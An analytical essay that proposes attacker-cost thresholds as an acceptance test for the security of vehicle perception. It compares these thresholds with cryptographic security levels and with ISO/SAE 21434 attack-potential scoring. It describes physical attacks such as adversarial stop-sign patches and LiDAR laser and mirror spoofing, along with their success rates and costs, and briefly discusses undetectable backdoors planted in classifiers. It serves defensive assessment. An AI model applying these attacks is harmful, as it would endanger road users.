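# Attacker cost thresholds as an acceptance test for vehicle perception security

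## Physical attacks on vehicle perception and the claim that they cost too much

An automated vehicle steers and brakes based on the output of its perception system, the sensors and software that detect and classify its surroundings. A physical attack makes perception err by changing the scene or directing a signal at a sensor, without access to the vehicle's computers. A sticker on a road sign or a laser pointed at the sensor on the roof can be such an attack. Security researchers have published physical attacks since 2017, and a developer who wants to put a vehicle on public roads needs an answer to them. Hardly any developer could show that no attack will ever work, so a more modest answer is that every working attack takes more money, time, skill, knowledge, equipment or access than likely attackers have. Cryptographers similarly grade ciphers by the work needed to break them.

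### From sensor to brakes

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's name for a critical review), divide driving software into perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning works out a safe path through them, and control issues the steering, braking and acceleration commands. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an error in perception can affect the braking commands.

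Most vehicles in this literature use some combination of cameras, LiDAR and radar. A camera produces a flat image, and a neural network marks each object in it with a box, a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. Cameras are cheap and good for identifying objects, but they work poorly in low light. LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out infrared laser pulses and times their return. A pulse takes about two thirds of a microsecond to come back from a wall 100 metres away. Thousands of these measurements form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional map that software searches for clusters shaped like cars or people. Radar works similarly with radio waves. It measures distance and speed well, even in fog and rain, but captures much less detail.

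The vehicle then has to combine these sources. In early fusion, the software merges the raw data before looking for objects. In late fusion, it detects objects separately for each sensor and then matches the detections. A tracker links detections across frames to give each object a history and a velocity, and a prediction module extrapolates each object's path for the planner to use.

Tracking and prediction can reduce or enlarge the error an attack causes. A false detection that lasts a single frame may never reach the planner. But in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how a phantom vehicle at middle distance can cause a hard brake when the prediction module extrapolates its movement and predicts a collision. They conclude that "component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm". Here, system-level success means that an attack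 changes what the vehicle does or reports, not just one model's output on one frame.

### The kinds of physical attack

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) reviews 56 papers on physical attacks from 2017 to 2023 and sorts the attacks into eight kinds.

- A printed image is a flat picture of, say, a pedestrian, which a camera-only detector labels as a real one.
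- A patch is a sticker or poster with a computed pattern that causes a neural network to overlook or mislabel the object beneath it.
- Camouflage extends such a pattern over the whole surface of an object, so that it works from more angles.
- A shaped object misleads through its geometry, which can affect LiDAR as well as cameras.
- Projected light puts a false figure into the scene or a flare into the lens.
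- Lasers and infrared light disturb a camera's image or write false distances into a LiDAR's point cloud.
- Sound, at the right frequency, upsets the sensor that stabilises a camera's image.
- Electromagnetic interference induces a voltage in a LiDAR's timing circuits and corrupts its measurements.

The boundaries between the eight categories are loose. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier classified it as 80 km/h. The attack used light but no projection. Forged radio signals against radar are also not listed separately, although Zhang and colleagues treat them as a separate family.

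Across these kinds of attack, attackers have three goals: to hide a real object, to make the system detect one that is not there, or to get a real object mislabelled. The same sticker technique can serve any of these goals, but the difficulty can vary greatly between them.

### Why an adversary is awkward for a safety case

Developers of automated vehicles usually present their argument for safety in a safety case. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines the term as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". In AAIP's *Making the case for safety*, a blog post from a safety-assurance programme at the University of York, the top claim is that the system will behave safely in all conditions of its operational design domain,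 meaning the roads, speeds and weather its developer intends it for.

Much of the evidence for such a claim is statistical. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) requires a vehicle to have a lower accident rate than the average German driver, which it puts at 10⁻⁵ per hour. It bases its model on the intervals between road hazards and the duration of perception failures. If accidents occur at a constant rate, about 300,000 hours of accident-free driving would support a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour at 95% confidence.

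The constant rate is the weak point. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) limits such models to an unchanging vehicle under statistically unchanging conditions, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) adds that events may not be independent of one another either. Both papers have ordinary causes in mind, such as software updates. An attacker breaks the assumptions more thoroughly. Write the accident rate as a sum over driving conditions:

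$$\lambda = \sum_{s} w_s \, r_s$$

where $w_s$ is the share of driving time spent in condition $s$ and $r_s$ the accident rate in that condition. For a condition like "stop sign with a computed pattern on it", $w_s$ in ordinary traffic is practically zero. The vehicle could fail there every single time and $\lambda$ would not move. An attacker who puts the pattern on a sign raises $w_s$ to one for every vehicle at that junction, and can do the same tomorrow at another. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, make the point in general terms: in adversarial settings an attacker can control the environment around the vehicle in order to exploit its weaknesses.

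Estimating how often people attack vehicles would be an unreliable way to repair the model, because that frequency depends on how easy the attacks are and who has heard of them, and a video of a successful attack could change it within a week. A cost claim avoids this forecast because it concerns who is able to cause the bad condition, not how often it will occur.

### The cost claim

In words: every attack in scope that causes the hazard with at least a stated probability costs more than the defined adversary can spend. As a formula:

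$$\min_{\,a \in A,\; P(H \mid a)\, \ge\, p} C(a) \; > \; B$$

$A$ is the set of attacks in scope. It might contain all physical attacks from the roadside, by day and by night, at any speed the vehicle may drive. The claim does not cover attacks that the developer leaves out of $A$, so a list of published attacks is a poor choice for $A$.

The hazard $H$ should be an event on the road, such as entering a junction without stopping, rather than a wrong label in one camera frame.

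The condition $P(H \mid a) \ge p$ excludes attacks that are too unreliable to count, but its strictness depends on whether the probability is measured over one pass or many. A sticker stays on its sign and acts on every vehicle that passes. If passes were independent, an attack that works on only 1% of them would cause the hazard at least once in 500 passes with a probability above 99%. A value of $p$ that looks strict for a single pass can therefore be lax if the attacker does not care which vehicle is affected.

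$C(a)$ is the cost of the attack, and $B$ is the adversary budget, which covers the money, time, skill, knowledge, equipment and access that the defined adversary is assumed to have. Both include different kinds of resources, so someone who has only five dollars can't carry out an attack that needs five dollars and a copy of the vehicle's neural network. Strictly, the claim is that each working attack needs at least one thing the adversary lacks. A single minimum cost exists only after someone has combined the different resources into one number.

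The whole left-hand side is the cost floor, which is the cost of the cheapest attack that works, whether or not anyone has found it. The cost threshold is the amount that a developer must show this floor exceeds before an assessor accepts the vehicle.

The formula takes a minimum because an attacker needs only one attack and can choose the cheapest. Suppose a laser attack takes about $10,000 of equipment, as Chakraborty and Chen estimate for one set-up, and a poster from an ordinary printer causes the same hazard. The attacker can cause that hazard for the price of the poster, so the average of the two costs overstates the expense. Adding ten more exotic attacks to the list would raise the average without making the vehicle any less exposed.

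### Two attackers

Two imagined attackers will serve as running examples. One, the sign attacker, stands at the roadside and wants a vehicle to miss a stop sign. He has never examined the vehicle's software. He has a transfer attack, which is developed on one model and used on another that the attacker has not examined.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published sticker attacks and tested them on four recent production cars. They developed each attack on two public models, then drove the cars past the resulting signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack and target, with three runs each. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the sign in all three runs. In the other two, both with stop signs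 on the same car model, it never displayed the sign.

The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers, but this overall rate does not describe the risk for any one car model. On one model, two published attacks worked in every run, so its cost floor is no higher than the price of the cheaper sticker. The tests found no working attack on the other three cars, but three failures in three runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an attack that succeeds up to 63% of the time. Similarly, three successes in three runs show only that the success rate is at least about 37%, so whether either sticker meets the required success rate depends on $p$.

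The tests also measured the sign shown on the dashboard, not how the car drove. A car that knows its stop signs from a stored map might stop anyway, and Zhang and colleagues treat a misread sign as able to cause a traffic violation only where there is no map data. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least 60 seconds after the researchers had hidden it, and cleared it only on driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. With ten independent moments and a 0.9 probability of success at each, the attack would succeed only about 35% of the time. Memory makes it easier to plant a false sign, since a single detection is enough. This is consistent with the result in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), where false signs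 appeared on the displays of two commercial vehicles in 97% of runs. Memory does not always prevent an attack from hiding a sign, though, since the car that the stickers fooled was one of the three that had it.

The sign attacker could also leave the sign visible and try to make the system misread it. In the digital tests in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), the hardest label change was from stop sign to speed limit, probably because the two signs look so different. Both attacks belong in $A$ because they lead to the same hazard.

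An attacker at the roadside can also fire a laser at a vehicle's LiDAR so that an obstacle ahead vanishes from the point cloud. Until recently, this had been shown only under laboratory conditions, with targets that were stationary or moving at 5 km/h or less. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack from 110 metres away on a vehicle moving at 60 km/h on a straight, flat road. The attack made objects disappear with at least 96% success until the vehicle was within its braking distance of 20 metres. In another test, a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system, failed to detect a car-sized obstacle and hit it. According to the project page, that test took place at 5 km/h on a closed private road at night, so the high-speed result and the collision come from separate experiments. Extending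 the result to a vehicle with several sensors also requires assuming that the software gives LiDAR more weight than the cameras when it fuses their data.

### Three questions inside one inequality

For either attacker, the cost claim depends on three things, each needing a different kind of evidence. The size of $B$ is a judgement about people, and partly a policy choice about which of them a manufacturer should have to withstand, so it cannot be determined by examining the vehicle.

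The cost of the cheapest known attack has to be measured, which is harder than adding up the prices of its parts. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found that most had tested attacks on recorded data or in simulation, and only some had tried them physically. For many published attacks, then, nobody knows whether they reach $p$ on a real road.

The hard question is whether a cheaper attack exists that nobody has found. A demonstrated attack shows that the cost floor is at most what that attack costs. If that amount is within $B$, the claim is false. If it is above $B$, the claim is neither refuted nor proven, because proving it requires a lower bound on the cost floor and a demonstration gives only an upper bound.

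Most earlier work on deceiving LiDAR used lasers, so a developer estimating the cost of an attack would naturally have priced a laser rig. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) then reported that mirrors, which redirect the sensor's own beam, can hide real objects and add false ones without a laser. If a mirror can cause the same hazard on the same vehicle, the price of a laser rig does not support the claim that the attack costs too much, and a developer who relied on that price was wrong from the start.

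## What cryptographic security levels measure and what carries over

Cryptographers also have to judge a system against attacks that nobody has found yet. They use a security level, which estimates in bits how much work the best known method needs to break a cipher. Banks, governments and browser makers use this number to choose their encryption, although, as with the developer's price for a laser rig, an easier attack may exist. Whether a vehicle developer can use the same approach depends on how cryptographers arrive at the number and why they trust it.

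### From a game to a number of bits

The calculation starts with a game that defines what counts as a break. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes a game between a challenger, who runs the scheme honestly, and an adversary, who tries to defeat it. In a common game for encryption, the adversary submits two messages. The challenger picks one at random, encrypts it with a secret key and returns the result, and the adversary has to identify which message it was. Guessing blindly succeeds half the time, so cryptographers call the scheme secure if no efficient adversary can win noticeably more often. Every round ends in a win or a loss, and the same rules apply to every attacker.

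Then the cryptographer needs the best known attack. For a good cipher this usually means trying keys until one fits. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) gives a tiny example, a key of 5 bits, which an adversary can guess with probability 1/32. By a common convention, if the best known attack takes $T$ operations and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, the security level is

$$k = \log_2 \frac{T}{\varepsilon}$$

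A single guess at the 5-bit key has $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1/32$, which gives 5 bits of security. Trying all 32 keys has $T = 32$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, which also gives 5 bits. An attacker who stops early succeeds with probability proportional to the number of keys tried.

A cost model converts the operations into time and money. Leurent and Peyrin estimated in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* that a GTX 1060, a consumer graphics card, would need 27 years to evaluate the hash function SHA-1 about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ times, or roughly 4.1 billion times a second. The card rented for $35 a month, so the job would cost about $11,000.

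A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If testing one key takes as long as one SHA-1 evaluation, one card would need 2.6 × 10²¹ years to try them all. A billion cards would need 2.6 trillion years, about 190 times the age of the universe. The rent is about 10²⁴ dollars in either case, because extra cards shorten the job without reducing the total work. Treating the two operations as equally fast is crude, but an error by a factor of 1,000 would change the result by only 10 bits.

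Designers increase the attacker's work by lengthening the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the attacker's work grows exponentially with key length, while the user's work hardly grows. AES, the standard cipher, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key gives the user 40% more work and the attacker 2¹²⁸ times as many keys to search.

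Longer keys add less security in public-key methods such as RSA, because the mathematical structure of these methods allows faster attacks than trying every key. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, rate a 2,048-bit RSA key at 112 bits of security and a 3,072-bit key at 128. The longer key still strongly favors the designer, since it multiplies the attacker's work by about 65,000 and the signer's work by roughly three.

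### An estimate without a proof

Nobody has proved that breaking a 128-bit cipher takes 2¹²⁸ operations. Most security proofs in cryptography are reductions, which show that anyone who broke a protocol could also solve some well-known problem, such as factoring a large number. Cryptographers still have to assume that the problem is hard, and their evidence is that many capable people have tried and failed to solve it quickly.

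A new attack can suddenly lower a security estimate. SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, had passed several rounds of NIST's public evaluation before the attack in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) broke its smallest recommended version in about an hour on a single processor core. The earlier estimate of SIKE's security had correctly described the best attack known at the time. A security level is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum cost of an attack, as is the price of a demonstrated attack on a vehicle.

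Cryptographers leave a safety margin. Attackers with ordinary academic budgets have carried out computations of around 2⁶⁴ operations. Searching for a 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ times as many, which leaves room for faster machines and better methods. Cryptographers also attack deliberately weakened versions of a cipher to see how close attacks come to breaking the full one. On AES-128, the known attacks that are much faster than key search reach at most seven of the ten rounds.

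### How SHA-1 became affordable to break

SHA-1 is an example of how such a margin shrinks over time. It condenses a message of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, which software then signs in place of the message. An attacker who finds a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint, can use a signature on one as a valid signature on the other. Finding a collision in a perfect 160-bit function would take about 2⁸⁰ evaluations, which would cost about $3.9 billion at the rental price quoted above.

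Around 2005, cryptanalysts published a method for finding SHA-1 collisions that they estimated would take 2⁶⁹ evaluations. Nobody completed a collision until 2017, when a team that included Google researchers used an improved version. drand's *How many RTX 5090 do you need to find a SHA-1 collision* (2025) puts the effort at 110 years of computing on a single graphics card, and Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It’s Finally Time to Ditch It* puts the cost at $110,000 in rented cloud computing. Leurent and Peyrin then made the method about 11 times cheaper on the same card, which brought the price down to $11,000.

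They also carried out a more dangerous attack, in which the attacker chooses how both messages begin, for example with two different people's names. They estimated the cost at $45,000 but paid $75,000, partly because rental prices were higher at the time and partly because they lost time tuning the attack. Using 900 graphics cards for two months, they made two encryption keys under different names, so that a third party's signature on one was also valid for the other.

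Forecasts overestimated the attacker's cost. In 2012 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier estimated that a collision cost about $2.77 million and expected the price to fall to $43,000 by 2021. He had allowed for cheaper computing, but cryptanalysts also improved the method, and by 2020 the price was about a quarter of his 2021 figure. The price also depends on the attacker's equipment. *On the Cost of ASIC Hardware Crackers* studies what the same attacks would cost on purpose-built chips, which an attacker with enough capital might prefer to rented graphics cards.

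### How NIST retires a strength

NIST uses these estimates to schedule the retirement of cryptographic methods, sometimes years in advance. Barker and Roginsky's draft requires at least 112 bits of security for US federal data and classes methods by status. An "acceptable" method is approved for use, a "deprecated" one may be used if the data's owner weighs the risk, and a "disallowed" one may not be used to protect new data. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and banned it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, more than three years before anyone had produced a collision. Under the draft, federal agencies would have to stop using SHA-1 for any protection and raise ciphers and hash functions from 112 to 128 bits by 1 January 2031.

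The newest dates respond to the threat of large quantum computers, which do not exist yet but could break RSA and related public-key methods. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, set out how agencies should replace these methods. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST plans to deprecate them after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, while ciphers with at least 128 bits of security can stay. Barker and Roginsky had proposed deprecating only the weaker key sizes after 2030. As Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, the final report applies that date to every approved size of RSA and elliptic-curve key, since longer keys offer little protection against an attacker with a quantum computer.

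### One calculation, many victims

A security level normally describes an attack on one target, which can mislead when many targets share a component. In Diffie-Hellman key exchange, two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Both use the same large public prime number, and an eavesdropper who wants the key has to solve a hard problem, the discrete logarithm, in the group of numbers defined by that prime. Millions of other computers may use the same prime.

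In 2015 researchers showed how much this sharing helps an attacker. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a later version of that work, that three of the four stages of the best known method depend only on the prime. They ran these stages for a 512-bit group, which took about a week and 89,000 processor-core hours. They could then break any single connection in that group in about 70 seconds on one server. US export rules in the 1990s had imposed such short primes, and many servers still accepted them. The team's Logjam attack used a flaw in the protocol for secure web connections to force a browser and a server down to this weak setting. Of the popular websites that allowed the setting, 82% used the same prime.

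If $F$ is the cost of the shared calculation, $v$ the cost of each attack after it and $n$ the number of targets, the average cost per target is

$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

The shared part of the work takes one core about ten years, or about five minutes per connection when spread over a million connections. The team therefore advised operators to use primes of at least 2,048 bits, and browser makers stopped accepting the shortest primes.

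A manufacturer that installs one perception model in every car of a series creates a similar shared component. An attacker can buy one of the cars and spend months developing a pattern, and later uses may require only a printout and a trip to the sign. If a sticker fools one production car in every run, as two did in Wang and colleagues' tests, other cars of that model with the same software will probably fail too, so $n$ should be closer to the number sold than to one.

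The repair is also harder than it was for Diffie-Hellman. A server operator can change to a longer prime by editing a configuration file. A manufacturer that wanted a different perception model in each car would have to train and validate all of them, and might gain little, because transfer attacks often work across models that share training data or architecture. A developer who quotes an attack cost therefore has to state whether it includes $F$, and for how many targets, since assigning all of $F$ to a single car overstates the vehicle's security. Measurements are needed to determine how far publication and sale reduce the amortised cost of a patch.

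### The analogy, item by item

The cryptographic practice of defining security as a game between a challenger and an adversary carries over to perception, with some arbitrary choices. For an attack on a stop sign, the challenger might choose a vehicle, a junction, a speed and the weather. The adversary then alters the scene within agreed limits, and wins if the vehicle enters the junction without stopping. The limits are the hardest part to set. Anyone can pull a bin bag over a stop sign, but a careful human driver would then miss it too, so the rules have to exclude scenes in which a person would also fail, and someone has to judge each borderline case. The conditions also matter, because a sticker may work in low sun and fail in drizzle, whereas a cipher's strength doesn't depend on the weather. A standard could fix the conditions and the number of passes, so that two laboratories could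 test the same sticker and compare results.

Cryptography also has a dominant resource. Nearly every attack on a cipher consumes computation, and because computation has a public rental price, a number of operations can be converted into dollars. The conversion can still be rough. In 2015, Adrian and colleagues estimated that the hardware for attacking one 1,024-bit group would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but four years later their estimate was about $13 million. A physical attack requires several different kinds of resources. The sign attacker may need an afternoon at a junction without being noticed, and the laser attacker needs optical skill and somewhere to aim from. Assessors can combine these in a points score, but the relative weight of a week of expert time and access to a restricted document is a convention. The requirements also don't fall together, since a good tutorial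 can remove most of the skill requirement in a day without lowering the price of the laser.

Key length is the most important feature of cryptographic security levels that doesn't carry over, because perception has no known equivalent. A developer can add training data, train on attacked images or install another sensor, and each may make attacks harder, but no rule relates the amount of any of them to the attacker's cost. The extra sensor seems most like a key, since an attacker might then have to deceive both sensors at once. Cryptographers do something similar during the change to quantum-resistant methods. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memorandum to federal agencies, describes hybrid schemes that combine an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker must break both, provided the implementation is correct.

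Sensor fusion gives a weaker guarantee than a longer key. An attacker may need to deceive only the sensor to which the software gives more weight, and a single shaped object may affect both sensors, so the costs of attacking each do not simply add up. A fusion rule that makes one attack harder can also make another easier, whereas lengthening a cipher's key does not create this kind of tradeoff. If a vehicle brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker must deceive both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one to cause a needless emergency stop. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors agree, planting a phantom obstacle becomes harder and hiding a real one becomes easier.

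A perception system has no equivalent of a cipher's secret key, which lets the legitimate user do little work while an attacker must do an enormous amount. Genuine and doctored stop signs reach the camera through the same open channel, and the system has to respond correctly to signs from strangers with whom it has exchanged nothing beforehand. The model's internal parameters may be confidential, but every car in the series contains them, and a transfer attack does not need them.

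Perception has a substantial record of attack research, but the models change often. Cryptanalysts have attacked the same AES since its adoption in 2001, so each failed attack adds to the evidence that a cipher still in use is secure. A manufacturer may replace its perception model several times a year, and failed attacks on the old model are weak evidence about the new one. Most attack papers are also about public models, which are easy to obtain. The record for a particular production vehicle may be a handful of runs by one team.

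The margin between the cost of the cheapest known attack and the adversary's budget is easiest to compare in bits. If the cheapest known attack on a vehicle needs a $10,000 laser set-up and the adversary has $1,000, the ratio is ten, or 3.3 bits. A result published in 2005 reduced the work needed to attack SHA-1 by 11 bits in one step, a factor of about 2,000. For a vehicle to survive a step of that size, the cheapest known attack would have to cost $2 million. Cryptographers get margins of 2⁶⁴ by lengthening a key. Vehicle developers have no comparable way to increase their margin, so a discovery that would be routine in cryptography could turn a claim that was true as far as anyone knew into a false one.

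### Robust classifiers built on hard problems

Some theorists have looked for a firmer connection, in which the difficulty of a cryptographic problem would make a classifier robust. Some of their results show that the difficulty can hinder the developer instead of the attacker. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification task for which a highly robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption.

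In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020) constructed a task and a classifier for which small input changes can cause errors. An attacker with unlimited computing power would find these changes, but one with realistic computing power cannot without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption. The inputs carry digital signatures, which the classifier can check and the attacker cannot forge. They also proved that any task with such a gap between the two attackers requires hard problems of the kind that cryptography uses.

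This existence result shows that an attacker's limited computation can in principle make a classifier safer, but it does not give the dollar cost of attacking one with a poster. The task was designed to contain signatures, and nobody has shown that recognising a stop sign has a comparable structure. A road authority could perhaps attach a signed code to its signs, although an attacker might copy the whole sign to another junction or cover it, and pedestrians carry no signatures. The theorem also limits the attacker to small changes in the input data, whereas a printed object can change a large part of the image. It protects against attackers who lack computing power, which is rarely a constraint for sign attackers, since researchers already compute effective patterns on ordinary hardware. Hardness theorems usually describe how work grows with problem size, so even a suitable theorem would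 need a cost model to give a dollar figure.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used signatures for the opposite purpose, to hide a trigger in a classifier. The trigger lets a dishonest developer change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. An efficient tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. Such tests on the finished model therefore cannot always reveal an easy attack, even in principle, if the developer meant to hide one. The problem is milder when the developer is honest, but the theorem gives no lower bound on the attacker's cost in that case either.

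### What can be said for the analogy

Cost thresholds rest on the best known attack, as do the security estimates for most of the encryption in use. Rejecting the thresholds for that reason would mean rejecting most encryption too. Vought's memorandum orders federal agencies to protect their most sensitive systems with new key-exchange algorithms by the end of 2030, and it describes such algorithms as "believed to be sufficiently secure", a belief based on a ten-year public evaluation. It also tells agencies to build systems that let them switch algorithms with little disruption, which is a sensible precaution when relying on an unproven estimate.

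Much of a security level's value comes from its expiry date and the published reasoning behind it. Because cryptanalysts had published their estimates for SHA-1, NIST could act before an attacker had succeeded, and anyone who disagreed could check the arithmetic. The US export rules, by contrast, in effect set a cost threshold for a named adversary but gave it no expiry date. Officials wanted only the National Security Agency to be able to break 512-bit keys. Servers went on accepting the keys long after the rules had lapsed, and by 2015 a university team could break them in a week.

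Publishing a date for replacing a cryptographic algorithm doesn't guarantee prompt action. According to MeriTalk, NIST found that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years from the new standard to full use. Leurent and Peyrin still found SHA-1 signatures in many applications almost a decade after SHA-1 was deprecated. Cars also stay on the road for many years, but a developer that can update perception software remotely may be able to move faster.

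A rough cost estimate is good enough when every price in its range leads to the same decision. Revising the 1,024-bit estimate to $13 million changed it by a factor of ten or more, but a large state could afford either amount, so the advice to use longer primes stayed the same. Similarly, if the cheapest known attack on a vehicle costs between $50 and $500 and the adversary has $5,000, an assessor can refuse the vehicle without settling the exact price. If the estimate is between $10,000 and $100,000, the whole range exceeds the adversary's budget, which favours the developer, but accepting the vehicle also assumes that no one will find a cheaper attack.

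## Defining the adversary and scoring an attack

An assessor needs a written adversary budget to compare with the cost of an attack. The adversary's resources have no common unit, so security engineers list each one separately in an adversary profile and score attacks on a similar set of factors. Car makers usually take their scoring scheme from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for automotive cybersecurity engineering.

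### Writing an adversary profile

*Cyber threat assessment via attack scenario simulation* (Moskal, Yang and Kuhl, 2017) models network attackers by their capability, opportunity, intent and preferences. The same properties suit a vehicle's adversary if the profile splits them into entries that someone else can check. Capability becomes money, time, skill, knowledge of the vehicle and equipment. Opportunity is access to the road, the sign or a car of the same model. Intent covers the goal, and whether the adversary wants one particular vehicle or as many as possible. The most important preference is how willing the adversary is to risk being caught.

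The four profiles below are invented examples. A developer would have to defend every entry.

| | Prankster | Criminal group | Competent researcher | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A video of a confused car | Stop a chosen lorry and rob it | A published result | Harm one person, or disrupt traffic |
| Money | $200 | $100,000 | $20,000 for equipment | No practical limit |
| Time | One week | Six months | Six months | Years |
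| Skill | Layman | One hired expert | Expert | Experts in several fields |
| Knowledge | Public | Restricted, from a workshop | Public | Strictly confidential |
| Equipment | Standard | Specialised | Specialised | Several purpose-built devices |
| Access | Minutes at a public roadside | Repeated roadside visits, a car of the same model | Own test car on a closed road | Long surveillance, brief chances to act |
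| Tolerance of being caught | Moderate | Low | Works openly, with permission | Very low |
| Target | Whoever drives past | One vehicle at a time | One car model | One vehicle or a fleet |

The adversary's goal determines which attacks they would use. A patch that affects every passing car suits the prankster. The criminal group is targeting one lorry, and a patch could make other cars run the stop sign earlier in the day and bring the police to the junction. The group might prefer a laser that it can switch on when the lorry arrives, even if it costs much more. The minimum in the cost claim should therefore be taken only over attacks that serve the adversary's goal.

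An attacker who wants to avoid being caught is better off with the patch than the laser. The person who puts up the patch can be far away when a car reaches the sign, whereas the laser attacker has to be near the road as the vehicle passes.

Access should be scored twice, once for developing an attack and once for using it. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) defines five attacker profiles based on access to a car's electronic components. An owner has unlimited time with their own vehicle, a workshop has hours or days, and an unauthorised stranger has minutes to hours. An analyst can buy the same part second-hand and study it in a laboratory indefinitely. A remote attacker can reach only what is accessible through software. Someone developing an adversarial patch is in the analyst's position and needs access to the junction only to put the patch up.

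A profile of people who intend harm would leave out researchers, who would not put a patch on a public road. Researchers still matter to the claim because they are usually the first attackers, and the other three attacker types can read their papers.

### The attack-potential scale

Developers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). They identify what an attacker could damage and by which paths, rate the harm and the feasibility of each path, and combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. If several paths lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility among them, which matches the minimum in the cost claim. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment of the whole vehicle for type approval, the official permission to sell a model.

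The standard leaves the method of rating feasibility open, and its Annex G offers three examples. The most detailed one uses attack potential, a points score for the effort an attack needs. The assessor picks a level for each of five factors and adds the points. Breier and Hou give these values from the 2021 edition:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
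| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness as well as developing and applying the attack. Knowledge refers to how closely the manufacturer guards the information an attacker needs. The window of opportunity is how much access to the target an attacker can get. Bespoke equipment is anything that someone has to build specifically for the attack.

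The point total, at most 57, determines the attack feasibility rating. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The same four ratings are used for a design's targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the rating it should reach once its security controls are in place.

The scale comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a manual for laboratories that evaluate the security of IT products. Common Criteria publishes the same material as the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), and the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) confirms that the content is the same. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists the manual's five bands. An attack that scores 0 to 9 points needs "basic" attack potential, 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high",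 and 25 or more "beyond-high". ISO/SAE 21434 combines the lowest two bands and keeps the other boundaries, but it rates how feasible an attack is, so an attack that needs high potential has low feasibility.

### First-attacker scores for the two cases

The scores below are illustrative and do not come from a published assessment. They apply to a first attacker, who has to develop the attack himself.

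| Factor | Patch on a stop sign | Laser against LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 6 months: 17 |
| Specialist expertise | expert: 6 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 11 | 31 |
| Attack feasibility rating | high | very low |

Both attackers work from published research, so neither needs the manufacturer's documents. The sign attacker uses an ordinary computer and printer and can easily reach a sign on a public street. The laser attacker has to assemble optical equipment and find a spot with a clear line of sight to the vehicle.

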